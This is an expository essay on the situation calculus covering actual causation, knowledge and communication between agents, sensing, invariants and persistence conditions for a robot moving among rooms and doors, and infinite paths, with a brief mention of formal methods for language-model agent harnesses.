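Liu and Belle based their 2025 definition on the but-for test. They define the cause as the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions. The effect must hold from the end of the stretch onwards, and removing the stretch, along with any later actions that then become impossible, must make the effect false. For example, a robot picks up C and then D, and the effect is that it is holding C or D. The cause is both actions, because without the first the robot would still be holding D. Working backwards gives only the first action.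 Liu and Belle concede that some readers will find their answer counterintuitive.

They proved that their stretch always includes every cause that Batusov and Soutchanski's method finds. But it also includes everything else that happened before the last of those causes. Junior isn't in Moscow until the final flight, so the cause of his being there is his entire journey, including the lost ticket and any book he read on the plane. The definition can exclude irrelevant events only if they come after the effect.

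In both accounts, each action has a known outcome. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* allows for histories in which an agent's actions are known but the environment's responses are not. In the paper's example, a robot moves from location 0 to 1, then 2, then 3. Locations 1 and 2 are risky, and the robot may become vulnerable when it enters either one. It is vulnerable at the end, which leaves three of the four possible courses of events.

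In two of the three possible courses of events that fit the final observation, the robot became vulnerable on entering location 1. In the third, it became vulnerable on entering location 2, which it could enter only because it had first moved to location 1. The move to location 1 is a cause in all three, so it *certainly* caused the vulnerability. The move to location 2 is a cause in only one, so it *possibly* caused the vulnerability. The course in which the robot was never vulnerable doesn't count, because it contradicts the final observation.

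Checking every course of events separately soon becomes impractical, since ten moves with two possible outcomes each allow 1,024 courses of events. The paper therefore extends regression to questions about causes. Regression turns a question about a sequence of actions into an equivalent question about the sequence without its last action. Repeating this step leaves a question about S0.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* adds quantities that change continuously. It gives two definitions of a primary cause and proves them equivalent. One of them supports a modified but-for test, which removes the supposed cause together with any actions that would otherwise have taken its place. If somebody paints a blue block red twice, the test removes both coats, and the block stays blue.

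The power plant shows why continuous change needs a separate definition. Its core heats up by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. Suppose the core starts at −50 degrees, the pipe ruptures after 5 seconds, the cooling fails after 10, and somebody measures the radiation after 20. The temperature passes 1,000 degrees at 18.75 seconds, when no action occurs. If we check the temperature only when an action occurs, we first find it above 1,000 at the measurement, so the older definition would make the measurement the cause. But the core would have been just as hot if nobody had measured the radiation, and it would have reached only 475 degrees by then if the cooling had not failed.

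## What Bob knows before and after Alice tells him

Junior's telegram changed what Daddy knew, and Daddy sold a block because of it, although the telegram itself moved no blocks in New York. Representing such a change requires a fluent for knowledge, which, like Open(D), can hold in some situations and not in others.

Davis (2005), in *Knowledge and Communication*, credits the method that has since become usual to the computer scientist Robert Moore. Moore treated situations as the *possible worlds* of modal logic, the ways things might be for all somebody knows. An *accessibility relation* connects them. K(Bob, s, s′) means that, as far as Bob knows in s, the present situation could be s′. (Many authors write s′ before s.) Bob knows p in s if p holds in every situation that he considers possible there:

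Holds(Knows(Bob, p), s) ↔ ∀s′ [K(Bob, s, s′) → Holds(p, s′)]

Suppose Bob is at work and can't remember whether he locked door D at home. The door is locked in the actual situation, S0. Let U0 be a situation just like S0 except that the door is unlocked. Bob can't tell the two apart, so he considers both possible. He doesn't know whether the door is locked, because it is locked in S0 but not in U0.

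Alice is at home and can see the bolt. She rings Bob and tells him that the door is locked. If people tell others only what they know, she can do this in S0 but not in U0. The situation after the call, S1, therefore has no counterpart with an unlocked door:

| Situation | Door | What Bob considers possible | "Bob knows that the door is locked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | locked | S0 and U0 | false |
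| U0 | unlocked | S0 and U0 | false |
| S1 | locked | S1 | true |

The change from S0 to S1 is material to "Bob knows that the door is locked" but not to "the door is locked".

If situations are histories, U0 can't arise from S0, because both come before any action. Representing Bob's ignorance therefore requires a second tree with its own starting point. McCarthy had wanted several starting points for other reasons.

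The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. Alice can see the bolt, so she considers only S0 possible in S0, and only U0 possible in U0. She therefore knows in both situations whether the door is locked. Before the call, Bob considers only these two situations possible, so he knows that Alice knows whether the door is locked.

Moore put three conditions on K, listed in course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003). The first is that the actual situation is always among those a person considers possible, so nobody knows anything false. The second is that someone who knows p knows that they know it, and the third is that someone who doesn't know p knows that they don't. Together, the conditions divide situations into groups, and the person can't tell apart the situations within a group. The third condition is doubtful for real people, who are often unaware of their own ignorance.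 Davis adopts all three for convenience.

The order of the quantifiers separates knowing *who* from knowing *that*:

∃x ∀s′ [K(Bob, s, s′) → Holds(In(x, Kitchen), s′)]

∀s′ [K(Bob, s, s′) → ∃x Holds(In(x, Kitchen), s′)]

In the first line, the same person is in the kitchen in every situation Bob considers possible, so he knows who is there. In the second, that person may be the butler in one situation and the cook in another, so Bob knows only that somebody is there. Davis needs this distinction for one of his test sentences, in which Alice tells Bob that learning who was in the kitchen at midnight will be enough for him to know who murdered Colonel Mustard.

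### Two of Alice's sentences

Davis wanted a theory in which people can tell each other about almost anything, including what others know and what others have told them. His Occurs has an extra argument, so that Occurs(e, s₁, s₂) means e begins in s₁ and ends in s₂. A conversation can therefore take time, and other events can happen during it.

Davis's Occurs(e, s₁, s₂) also differs from McCarthy's Occurs(e, s) because Davis's situations branch wherever somebody has a choice, and he doesn't mark any branch as the one that really happens. Occurs(e, s₁, s₂) is therefore closer to "s₂ is a possible result of e in s₁", and an event e is feasible in s₁ if there is at least one such s₂.

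Does(Alice, Inform(Bob, q)) is the event of Alice telling Bob that q. The content q is a fluent, and Davis's *comprehension axiom* provides one for every property of situations that the language can express:

∃q ∀s [Holds(q, s) ↔ α(s)]

Here α(s) is any formula about s that doesn't contain q. Without this axiom, we couldn't be sure that complicated messages exist.

"Alice tells Bob that no one had ever told her she had a sister" then becomes

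∃q { Occurs(Does(Alice, Inform(Bob, q)), S0, S1)

∧ ∀s [Holds(q, s) ↔ ¬∃a ∃r ∃s₁ ∃s₂ (s₂ < s

∧ Occurs(Does(a, Inform(Alice, r)), s₁, s₂)

∧ ∀s′ [Holds(r, s′) → ∃x Holds(Sister(x, Alice), s′)])] }

In the formula, Alice tells Bob some q, and the remaining lines define q. It holds in a situation s if no person a finished telling Alice any relevant r before s. The last line makes r relevant if r is true only in situations where Alice has a sister, so "Your sister Mary has arrived" is relevant. Davis also gives a more compact version, which amounts to using ↔ in the last line. That version covers only the message that she has a sister and nothing more, so Alice's statement would still be true if an uncle had mentioned Mary by name.

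In his other example of a message about messages, Alice tells Bob that everything he has ever told her was something she knew already:

∃q { Occurs(Does(Alice, Inform(Bob, q)), S1, S2)

∧ ∀s [Holds(q, s) ↔ ∀r ∀s₁ ∀s₂ (s₂ ≤ s

∧ Occurs(Does(Bob, Inform(Alice, r)), s₁, s₂)

→ Holds(Knows(Alice, r), s₁))] }

Whenever Bob has told Alice something, she already knew it in s₁, the situation in which he began to speak. Neither formula specifies what Bob or anyone else told her. The variable r ranges over all possible contents.

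### A confession

Davis uses the second sentence as a reply. Bob confesses to Alice that he has cheated on her, and she answers that he has never told her anything she didn't already know. Bob should now be able to work out that she knew about the cheating before he spoke.

The proof needs three assumptions about communication. If a speaker is able to talk to a hearer at all, the speaker can tell the hearer q if and only if the speaker knows q. People know which actions they have completed. And when a message ends, its hearer knows who sent it and what it was:

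Occurs(Does(a, Inform(b, q)), s₁, s₂) ∧ K(b, s₂, t₂) → ∃t₁ [Occurs(Does(a, Inform(b, q)), t₁, t₂) ∧ K(b, s₁, t₁)]

After Alice (a) tells Bob (b) that q, she has just told him that q in every situation t₂ that he then considers possible. In each case, she began telling him in a situation that he had considered possible at the start.

Let Cheated be the content of the confession and NoNews the content of the reply.

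1. Occurs(Does(Bob, Inform(Alice, Cheated)), S0, S1). Bob confesses.
2. Occurs(Does(Alice, Inform(Bob, NoNews)), S1, S2). Alice replies.
3. K(Bob, S2, T2). Let T2 be any situation that Bob considers possible at the end.
4. Occurs(Does(Alice, Inform(Bob, NoNews)), T1, T2) ∧ K(Bob, S1, T1), for some T1. This follows from lines 2 and 3 by the axiom about hearers.
5. Holds(NoNews, T1), because Alice can tell Bob only what she knows, and whatever she knows is true.
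6. Occurs(Does(Bob, Inform(Alice, Cheated)), T0, T1), for some T0. Bob knows in S1 what he has just told Alice, and T1 is one of the situations he considered possible then.
7. Holds(Knows(Alice, Cheated), T0), by lines 5 and 6 and the definition of NoNews.

Since T2 could be any situation that Bob considers possible in S2, he knows in S2 that Alice already knew. The proof depends on translating NoNews with s₂ ≤ s, so that it covers messages that end in s itself. The confession ends in T1, exactly when the reply begins, so with s₂ < s, Alice's reply would be about every earlier conversation except the confession that prompted it.

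It depends much more on Alice's honesty. A real Alice might have been shocked and hidden it. Davis's theory has no situation in which anyone says something they don't know to be true, and everyone in it knows this about everyone else. The theory doesn't cover a hearer who suspects a bluff.

Davis also proves a result about what someone can achieve by talking. Sam knows that it will be sunny on July 4 and can always talk to Bob, who can play tennis whenever it is sunny. It follows that Sam knows there is something he can do that will cause Bob to know he will be able to play on July 4. Bob already knows that sunshine makes tennis possible, because that law is an axiom and so is true in every situation, including all those he considers possible.

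In his third proof, Anne doesn't know that she has a sister, but she knows that somebody would have told her if she had one. Suppose she considered a situation possible in which she has a sister. In that situation someone would have told her, so she would know that she has a sister. By the conditions on K, she would then also know this in the actual situation, which contradicts the premise that she doesn't. Anne therefore knows that she has no sister. Because the premises include the assumption that she would have been told, this conclusion follows by ordinary logic, although it looks like a default.

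### Can a message make itself false?

If messages can be about messages, a paradox like Russell's may arise. (Russell's concerns the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.) Suppose it is raining when Alice begins to tell Bob that it is raining, but the rain stops before she finishes. Davis calls such a message *immediately obsolete*. By his definition, Alice has "misled" Bob in any situation where she has just finished sending him an immediately obsolete message.

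By the comprehension axiom, "Alice has misled Bob" is a fluent. If Alice notices that the rain has stopped, she knows that this fluent holds and can tell Bob that it does. If it still holds when she finishes telling him, her message is still true, so it isn't obsolete and she hasn't misled him, which is a contradiction. If it no longer holds, her message has become false, so she has misled him, which is also a contradiction.

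Davis rejects the argument's assumption that each act of telling has only one content. In his theory, two contents belong to the same act if the speaker and hearer share the knowledge that the contents are equivalent, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If Jack and Jane share the knowledge that Bush is the President and that 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue is the White House, then Jack can't tell Jane that Bush is at the White House without also telling her that the President is at 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue.

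Davis shows that in his models, where time advances in separate ticks, everybody always knows the time. So when Alice starts to tell Bob at 3:00 that it is raining, she also tells him "it is raining and it is 3:00", which is false by the time she finishes. The same happens with every message, so "Alice has misled Bob" is true after anything she tells him. This removes the contradiction, but the fluent no longer distinguishes the cases Davis introduced it for.

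The *unexpected hanging* is an older puzzle. A judge tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on one of the next 30 days and that he won't know that morning that it is the day. The prisoner reasons that it can't be day 30, since he would know that morning. That makes day 29 the last possible day, so the same argument rules it out, and so on back to day 1. They hang him on day 17, and he didn't know that morning that it was the day.

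In Davis's theory the judge can't make this announcement, because there is no situation in which the prisoner knows it to be true. A message describes the situation in which the speaker begins and all the branches that could follow, including those in which the judge says something else. If the judge knows that the day is 17, he could tell the prisoner that the hanging will happen by then, and the prisoner would know on the last morning. So it is false that the prisoner will be ignorant whatever happens. If the judge knows only a later limit, say day 20, the announcement is true, but he doesn't know that. For all he knows, he will tell the prisoner the limit and the hanging will take place on day 20.

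Davis doesn't claim that this solves the philosophical puzzle, and he describes a case where it fails. The judge knows that the hanging will be on day 17 but can communicate only by playing one of two tapes. One says that the hanging will take place within 30 days, and the other is the surprise announcement. He can't play the announcement, since the prisoner can't know it. That leaves only the other tape, which makes the announcement true, and the judge knows this, so he can play the announcement after all. Within his own theory, Davis answers "So what?" because he blames the added axiom that only two messages are possible. He concedes that this answer isn't enough for a richer theory, since someone could actually set up the two tapes.

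To rule out further surprises, Davis (2004) states two consistency theorems in an earlier draft of *Knowledge and Communication*. The first is that adding the axioms about knowledge and communication to a theory of the physical world never produces a contradiction, provided the theory has a suitable model in which time is discrete and has a beginning. The second also allows for sensing and for assumptions about what people know at the start. Davis wanted a broad class of models because a single one could be degenerate. For example, if the axioms were consistent only when everybody knew everything, no message would inform anyone.

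The theorems don't cover continuous time. The theory also doesn't apply to a letter that may take any number of days to arrive, because it requires the hearer to know when the speaker began. Davis developed the theory out of a larger one, written with Leora Morgenstern, about planning by several agents, which includes requests as well as information. In the larger theory, they had to weaken the comprehension axiom, so the content of a message can't mention requests or commitments.

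### Trying the handle

People also learn things by looking for themselves. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque gave K a successor state axiom, like any other fluent. Following the version in Kelly and Pearce (2015), *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus*, for one action at a time, it is

K(Bob, Result(a, s), s″) ↔ ∃s′ [K(Bob, s, s′) ∧ s″ = Result(a, s′) ∧ Poss(a, s′) ∧ (Agent(a) = Bob → Sensed(a, s′) = Sensed(a, s))]

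Sensed(a, s) is what action a reveals to the person who performs it in situation s. After an action, Bob considers possible the situations that would result from the same action in any situation he considered possible before. If he performed the action himself, he also rules out any earlier situation in which it would have revealed something different.

Suppose Bob is now at the door, still unsure whether it is locked, and tries the handle in S0. The two candidates for the resulting situation are the results of trying it in S0 and in U0. The handle doesn't turn in S0 but would have turned in U0, so Bob rules out the second candidate and knows that the door is locked. If he only knocks, both candidates remain, and he learns only that he has knocked.

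A single axiom thus covers every way actions change Bob's knowledge. Scherl and Levesque also extended regression to handle this axiom, so a question about what Bob will know can be reduced to one about what he knows now. They proved that if Moore's conditions on K hold at the start, they still hold after any action.

It is harder to show that someone still doesn't know something. In Davis's example, Sam doesn't know whether Herbert Hoover invented the vacuum cleaner, and Jack tells him that tea costs $2 a pound in Shanghai. It doesn't follow that Sam still doesn't know about Hoover, even though we would assume so. Sam could have already known that exactly one of the two claims was true, in which case he can infer from the price of tea that Hoover didn't invent the vacuum cleaner.

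Davis formulated a long frame axiom for ignorance but admitted that it doesn't help here, because the description of what Sam knew at the start is incomplete. Scherl and Levesque's theorem that ignorance persists avoids the difficulty by requiring that the person know of no such connection. Davis points out that one can add that condition in any particular case, but as far as he knew, nobody had found a general way to state that somebody knows only what the story mentions.

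### An invitation read behind Bob's back

The successor state axiom for K makes the strong assumption that in every situation Bob considers possible after action a, the last action was a, even if somebody else performed it in another city. He therefore always knows exactly which actions have happened.

Kelly (2008), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, shows the trouble with an invitation to a party. Alice and Bob are in a room with the invitation, and neither has read it. Reading it reveals where the party is. Anyone in the room would notice somebody reading it, and anyone outside wouldn't. Suppose Bob goes out, and Alice then reads the invitation:

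| | Scherl and Levesque's axiom | Kelly's axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Both are in the room | Bob knows that Alice doesn't know where the party is | Bob knows that Alice doesn't know where the party is |
| Bob has just left | he still knows this | he doesn't know whether she knows |
| Alice has read the invitation | he knows that she knows | he doesn't know whether she knows |

An earlier attempt to relax the assumption allows for any number of unnoticed actions by other people. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, used it for programs that arrange meetings. They warned that in general it would probably leave agents with too little knowledge, since an agent no longer knows the state of anything that others might have changed. Their application avoids this problem because only one program can change each user's schedule.

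Their axiom has another odd consequence. Just after Bob shuts a door, he knows that it is shut, because he considers possible only situations in which shutting it was the last action. If Alice then does anything, even something unrelated in another building, Bob no longer knows that the door is shut. He has noticed nothing, but under the axiom he has to consider it possible that somebody has opened it.

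Kelly makes knowledge depend only on what a person has observed. View(Bob, s) is the list of Bob's observations up to s, leaving out any event of which he noticed nothing. Start(s) is the situation in which the history s began, and K0 specifies which starting points Bob can't tell apart. Then

K(Bob, s, s′) ↔ Legal(s′) ∧ View(Bob, s′) = View(Bob, s) ∧ K0(Bob, Start(s), Start(s′))

where Legal(s′) means that each action in s′ was possible when it happened. Kelly doesn't use this formula as an axiom, because a fluent needs an axiom that works one action at a time. He proves it from a successor state axiom with two cases. If Bob observes nothing, what he considers possible stays the same. If he observes something, he considers possible every situation that an action with the same observations could have led to, and also every later situation that could follow without his noticing.

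The second case covers the moment Bob leaves the room. Alice hasn't read the invitation yet, but Bob already has to allow for the possibility that she has. In general, Bob knows φ only if φ is true in the situations that match his latest observation and he also knows, in Kelly's words, that "if φ were to become false, I would notice". When φ is "Alice doesn't know where the party is", the quoted condition means that Bob is in the room or Alice is not.

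Ordinary regression isn't enough to work out such a condition, because unnoticed sequences can be of any length. Kelly's method finds a condition that guarantees p now and after any one unnoticed action, then repeats the step until the condition stops changing. This process isn't guaranteed to stop for every theory. If nobody ever misses an action, it stops at once and the method reduces to Scherl and Levesque's.

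The method also lets Bob use the theory himself. Kelly proves that Bob can work out what he knows from his list of observations and what he knew at the start. He doesn't need to name the current situation, which he can't do because it is a history that may include events he missed.

People may also notice only part of an event. In an example by Kelly and Pearce, Ann and Bob hunt a monster called the Wumpus in a dungeon. Each sees what the other does if they are in the same room, hears it if they are in adjacent rooms, and otherwise notices nothing, except that everyone hears the Wumpus scream when it is shot. Changing what people can perceive requires new axioms about observations, but the axiom for K stays the same.

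Davis's theory also lets events go unnoticed, since it requires people to know only their own actions and the messages they receive. But in his models everyone always knows how many clock ticks have passed, whereas Kelly's agents may not even know how many actions have happened.

### Everything that follows

Suppose that q holds in every situation in which p holds, and that Bob knows p. By the definition of Knows, p holds in every situation he considers possible, so q does too, and Bob knows q. He therefore knows every logical consequence of what he knows, however long the proof. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. For example, Bob reaches the conclusion of the seven-line argument about his confession as soon as Alice stops speaking, and if he knows the rules of chess, he also knows the best move in every position.

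Logical omniscience also limits what people can learn from each other. In Davis's theory, a theorem is true in every situation, so everyone already knows it. Students whose mathematics teacher tells them a theorem learn only that she has spoken. Since all theorems hold in the same situations, telling Bob one theorem is also the same act as telling him any other.

Kurt Konolige, in *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986), represented beliefs as sentences instead. An agent has a set of initial sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and believes whatever the rules can derive from those sentences. If Bob has p and p → q but no rule for combining them, he believes both without believing q. The modeler has to choose Bob's rules. If none of them reverses a conjunction, he can believe "the door is shut and locked" without believing "the door is locked and shut".

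The content of a message can also be a sentence. Morgenstern had earlier treated it as a string of characters, which would let the teacher tell her class two different theorems. But Davis expects a theory of quoted strings to have many paradoxes, worse than the one about misleading Bob. A string can mention itself, as in "this message is false". His way of letting one act carry many contents may not help if each act has its own string.

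Other researchers keep the possible situations and limit what agents can know or work out. Kelly mentions Robert Demolombe and Pilar Pozos Parra, who restrict knowledge to single fluents and their negations. This makes reasoning easier, but Bob then can't know that the party is at Alice's or Carol's without knowing which. Logics of limited belief instead arrange beliefs in levels by how much reasoning they require.

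The objection mainly affects conclusions about what Bob does know. If the theory proves that he knows something, a real Bob with the same information could work it out but may not have done so yet. If it proves that he doesn't know whether Alice has read the invitation, a real Bob couldn't work that out from the same information, however long he thought about it.

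## Proving what holds in every future of a robot among doors

Most of the proofs so far have been about a few named situations, such as the one after Alice's call. An engineer who has to vouch for a robot also wants to know what holds in every situation it could reach, and on the history view there are infinitely many. *Reasoning about Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, 2024) teaches the standard methods with an example small enough to check by hand.

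A robot moves among three rooms, A, B and C. Door AB joins A and B, and door AC joins A and C. B is a control room with a button that opens all the doors. At the start the robot is in A, AB is open and AC is shut. The fluents are In(x), which holds when the robot is in room x, and Open(d), which holds when door d is open. The predicates Door(d, x, y) and ControlRoom(x) describe the building, which never changes, so they have no situation argument.

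The robot can go to a room if an open door joins it to the room it is in, and it can press the button if it is in a control room:

Poss(Goto(x), s) ↔ ∃r ∃d [Holds(In(r), s) ∧ Door(d, r, x) ∧ Holds(Open(d), s)]

Poss(OpenAll, s) ↔ ∃r [Holds(In(r), s) ∧ ControlRoom(r)]

The successor state axioms, slightly simplified, are:

Holds(In(x), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Goto(x) ∨ [Holds(In(x), s) ∧ ¬∃y a = Goto(y)]

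Holds(Open(d), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = OpenAll ∨ Holds(Open(d), s)

The axiom for Open has no clause for closing, because neither action closes a door. The initial facts are:

Holds(In(x), S0) ↔ x = A

Holds(Open(d), S0) ↔ d = AB

The theory also lists the doors and the control room, and it has unique names axioms.

### Checking a given plan

Suppose someone proposes the plan Goto(B), OpenAll, Goto(A), Goto(C) to get the robot to C. Let S1 to S4 be the situations after each action. Regression shows at once that the robot is in C in S4, because the last action is Goto(C). It also shows that AC is open in S4, because the second action is OpenAll and the last two don't affect doors.

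Neither answer depends on the initial facts, so neither shows that the robot can carry out the plan. For that, each action must be possible in the situation where the robot performs it:

| Action | Why it is possible |
|---|---|
| Goto(B) in S0 | the robot is in A, and AB is open |
| OpenAll in S1 | the robot is in B, a control room |
| Goto(A) in S2 | the robot is in B, and AB is still open |
| Goto(C) in S3 | the robot is in A, and the button has opened AC |

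The shorter plan Goto(B), Goto(A), Goto(C) fails this test. Its last step requires AC to be open after a trip to B and back, which regresses to AC being open in S0. As with the blocks, a proof that a plan works has to cover the goal and every precondition. The whole proof is first-order because regression turns each sentence into one about S0.

### Reading a plan off a proof

If nobody has proposed a plan, one can try to prove that a suitable situation exists. Let Executable(s) mean that every action in the history s was possible when it happened. The claim is

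∃s [Executable(s) ∧ Holds(In(C), s)]

Cordell Green showed in 1969 that a theorem prover can plan by proving such a sentence. The prover looks for a term to put in place of s, and on the history view that term is a plan. For the robot, the search can run backwards from the goal:

1. Let s be Result(Goto(C), s₃), so that the robot is in C. Only door AC leads there, so in s₃ the robot must be in A with AC open.
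2. Let s₃ be Result(Goto(A), s₂). The robot can come from B, so in s₂ it must be in B with both doors open.
3. Let s₂ be Result(OpenAll, s₁), which opens both doors. In s₁ the robot must be in B, and that also makes OpenAll possible.
4. Let s₁ be Result(Goto(B), S0). This is possible because the robot starts in A and AB is open.

Substituting each term into the one before gives

s = Result(Goto(C), Result(Goto(A), Result(OpenAll, Result(Goto(B), S0))))

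These are the four actions of the plan above, with the first action innermost. The proof is short because each step happened to use the right action. A program has to search among the alternatives and could send the robot back and forth between A and B indefinitely. The planner STRIPS avoids theorem proving about actions by keeping a list of current facts and adding and deleting facts with each action. Lespérance notes that this works only if the initial state is completely known.

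The proof must also be *constructive*, meaning that it produces the situation whose existence it proves. Suppose the button is broken, a third door joins B and C, and all we know about the two doors to C is that at least one is open. If AC is open, the robot can go straight to C; otherwise it can go by way of B. So in either case there is an executable situation with the robot in C, and the existential claim is provable. But no single sequence of moves is certain to work, so the robot has to look at a door before choosing.

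### Never in two rooms

An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every reachable situation. For example, the robot is never in two rooms at once. Let P(s) be the formula

∀x ∀y [Holds(In(x), s) ∧ Holds(In(y), s) → x = y]

Induction over situations works like induction over the natural numbers, with S0 in place of zero and an action in place of adding one:

∀P { P(S0) ∧ ∀a ∀s [P(s) → P(Result(a, s))] → ∀s P(s) }

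For the base case, the robot is in x in S0 only if x = A, and in y only if y = A. So if it is in both, x = y, and P(S0) is true.

*Step.* Assume P(s), and suppose that the robot is in x and in y in Result(a, s).

- If a is a Goto action, the second alternative in the axiom for In is false. So a = Goto(x) and a = Goto(y), and x = y by unique names.
- If a is any other action, the first alternative is false. So the robot was already in x and in y in s, and x = y by the assumption P(s).

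P is therefore true in every situation.

The induction axiom is second-order, because it begins with ∀P, a quantifier over properties. The other axioms can't replace it. They allow a stray situation U that no sequence of actions leads to from S0, with the robot in both A and B. One could add a first-order axiom that every situation except S0 results from some action, but this still allows a chain of stray situations running back forever. First-order logic can't rule out all such chains. (A separate first-order induction axiom for each formula would be enough to prove this invariant, though some stray situations would remain possible.)

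Second-order logic has a price. As Lespérance points out, no procedure can list all its valid sentences, so no theorem prover for it can be complete. How much this matters depends on the claim:

| Claim | Form | Where the induction axiom comes in |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is in C after the four actions | about S4 | not needed, because of regression |
| Some plan takes the robot to C | ∃s | not needed once somebody has found a plan |
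| The robot is never in two rooms | ∀s | needed |
| No plan takes the robot to C | ∀s | needed |

The last row explains why a planner may run forever on an impossible goal. Trying longer and longer plans never proves that no plan can reach the goal.

A theory of this kind is consistent if and only if its initial facts and unique names axioms are consistent, so checking it for contradictions requires only first-order reasoning. This check should come first because a guarantee proved from a contradictory theory is worthless.

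For many invariants, one can also avoid using the second-order axiom directly. Kelly describes a theorem by Lin and Reiter that does the induction once for all statements of a certain kind. To show that a statement φ, if true in S0, stays true whatever possible actions follow, it is enough to prove

∀s ∀a [φ(s) ∧ Poss(a, s) → φ(Result(a, s))]

Regression first rewrites Poss(a, s) and φ(Result(a, s)) as formulas about s alone. The remaining problem is an ordinary first-order one that uses only background facts, such as unique names and the list of doors.

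An invariant such as "whenever the robot is in C, door AC is open" depends on the condition Poss(a, s). The invariant is false after Goto(C) in S0, where that action is impossible. Every possible action preserves the invariant, because the robot can enter C only through AC when that door is open, and nothing shuts the door afterwards.

### From now on

An invariant holds in every situation that can follow S0. Partway through a task, the robot may need to know whether something will hold from now on, perhaps assuming that only certain kinds of action happen. Kelly and Pearce, in *Property Persistence in the Situation Calculus*, reduce such questions to questions about the current situation. The *persistence condition* of φ under α is a formula that is true in s exactly when φ holds in s and in every later situation reachable by actions satisfying α.

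The calculation is the same as Kelly's for actions that Bob doesn't notice, with α in place of "unnoticed". Each step allows for one more action and uses only first-order reasoning. The steps repeat until the formula stops changing, and Kelly proves that this final formula is the persistence condition.

Take φ to be "the robot is not in C", and let α allow every possible action. If the robot is always in exactly one of the three rooms, the calculation gives:

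| Further actions allowed | The robot can't reach C if it is |
|---|---|
| 0 | in A or B |
| 1 | in B, or in A with AC shut |
| 2 | in B with at least one door shut, or in A with AC shut |
| 3 | in A with AC shut |
| 4 | in A with both doors shut |
| 5 | in A with both doors shut |

The last two rows are the same, so the calculation stops. The robot can reach C unless it is in A with both doors shut. In S0, AC is shut but AB is open, so the table implies that no plan of three actions gets the robot to C but some plan of four does. This agrees with the plan above.

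"The robot is not in C" fails Lin and Reiter's test, because one action can make it false. The calculation strengthens it until it passes. When the robot is in A with both doors shut, no action is possible, so that condition can't become false.

The result doesn't depend on the initial facts, so a robot can compute it once and check it before each action to avoid making its own goal unreachable. Kelly also suggests letting α cover only one agent's actions, which shows when that agent needs help. For example, a robot shut in A needs somebody else to open a door.

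Kelly gives an example where the calculation never ends. We can picture it as an endless row of lamps, with an action that puts out any lamp whose right-hand neighbour is out. The first lamp is certain to stay lit through one action if the first two lamps are lit, through two actions if the first three are lit, and so on. The persistence condition is that all the lamps are lit, but the calculation never reaches that condition. The calculation always ends if there are finitely many objects and actions.

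### A door that can be shut again

"An opened door stays open" is easy to prove for this robot. If d is open in s, the axiom for Open makes it open in Result(a, s) for every a, and induction extends this to all later situations. The proof depends on the list of actions. Suppose an engineer gives the robot an arm with which it can close an open door of the room it is in:

Poss(Close(d), s) ↔ ∃r ∃x [Holds(In(r), s) ∧ Door(d, r, x) ∧ Holds(Open(d), s)]

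Holds(Open(d), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = OpenAll ∨ [Holds(Open(d), s) ∧ a ≠ Close(d)]

The second line must replace the old axiom for Open. Keeping the old axiom and adding that closing a door makes it shut would make the theory contradictory, because AB would be both open and shut after Close(AB).

Each of the earlier claims now needs another look:

| Claim about what can follow S0 | Without Close | With Close |
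|---|---|---|
| The four-action plan takes the robot to C | provable | provable |
| The robot is never in two rooms | provable | provable |
| An opened door stays open | provable | false |
| Whenever the robot is in C, AC is open | provable | false |
| Whatever the robot does, it can still get to C later | provable | false |

The first two proofs still work, since the plan closes no doors and closing a door doesn't move the robot. The induction step for "an opened door stays open" fails when a = Close(d). The fourth claim fails when the robot enters C and shuts the door behind it. The last fails after a single action, because AC is already shut in S0 and closing AB traps the robot.

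These claims became false because the engineer widened the context in the third sense distinguished at the start, the circumstances that a theory takes for granted, not because one situation changed into another. A proof about "every future" covers only the futures that the listed events can produce.

A persistence condition states the limitation in the claim itself. One can prove in both theories that an open door d stays open as long as nobody performs Close(d). An engineer who relies on this claim can see that it will still hold after a new action is added only if that action leaves open doors open.

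Adding other agents also weakens claims that a plan exists. Suppose the theory's actions include a caretaker shutting any door. There is still an executable situation in which the robot is in C, because in some futures the caretaker does nothing. But if he can shut AC each time the robot has opened it and come back to A, the robot cannot guarantee that it will reach C.

In some systems, the list of actions changes during a run. Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, studies this for agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. For example, loading a calculator module gives the agent a multiply action. Ji uses a causal action language instead of the situation calculus and treats loading and unloading as actions. The laws in force before a module loads determine whether it can load and what loading it directly does, but the resulting state must satisfy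 the new module's constraints.

Ji gives conditions under which adding a module preserves existing behaviour, and shows that unloading and reloading a module may not restore the earlier state. If the robot's closing arm were such a module, "an opened door stays open" would be false even before anybody loaded it, because in one possible future somebody loads it and the robot then shuts a door. Deciding whether a finite system can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than ordinary planning.

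A guarantee also depends on whether the axioms describe the right system, since a valid proof from wrong axioms may not apply to the robot's actual building. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for language-model agents, reports a benchmark on which models translated descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

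### Behaviour that never ends

Suppose the robot has to deliver something to C again and again, forever. No situation can represent all of this behaviour, since every situation is a finite history. In *Infinite Paths in the Situation Calculus (Extended Version)*, Khan and Lespérance (2015) therefore add a sort for infinite *paths*, with OnPath(p, s) meaning that situation s is on path p.

The main axiom for paths uses *action selection functions*, which assign an action to every situation. A starting situation and such a function determine an infinite sequence of situations. The axiom makes the paths correspond to exactly those sequences in which every action is possible. It is second-order because it quantifies over functions, but formulas can use ordinary first-order quantifiers over paths because paths are objects.

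With s ≤ s′ for "s′ is s or comes after it", and Starts(p, S0) for "p starts at S0", the claim that the robot can keep returning to C is

∃p { Starts(p, S0) ∧ ∀s [OnPath(p, s) → ∃s′ (s ≤ s′ ∧ OnPath(p, s′) ∧ Holds(In(C), s′))] }

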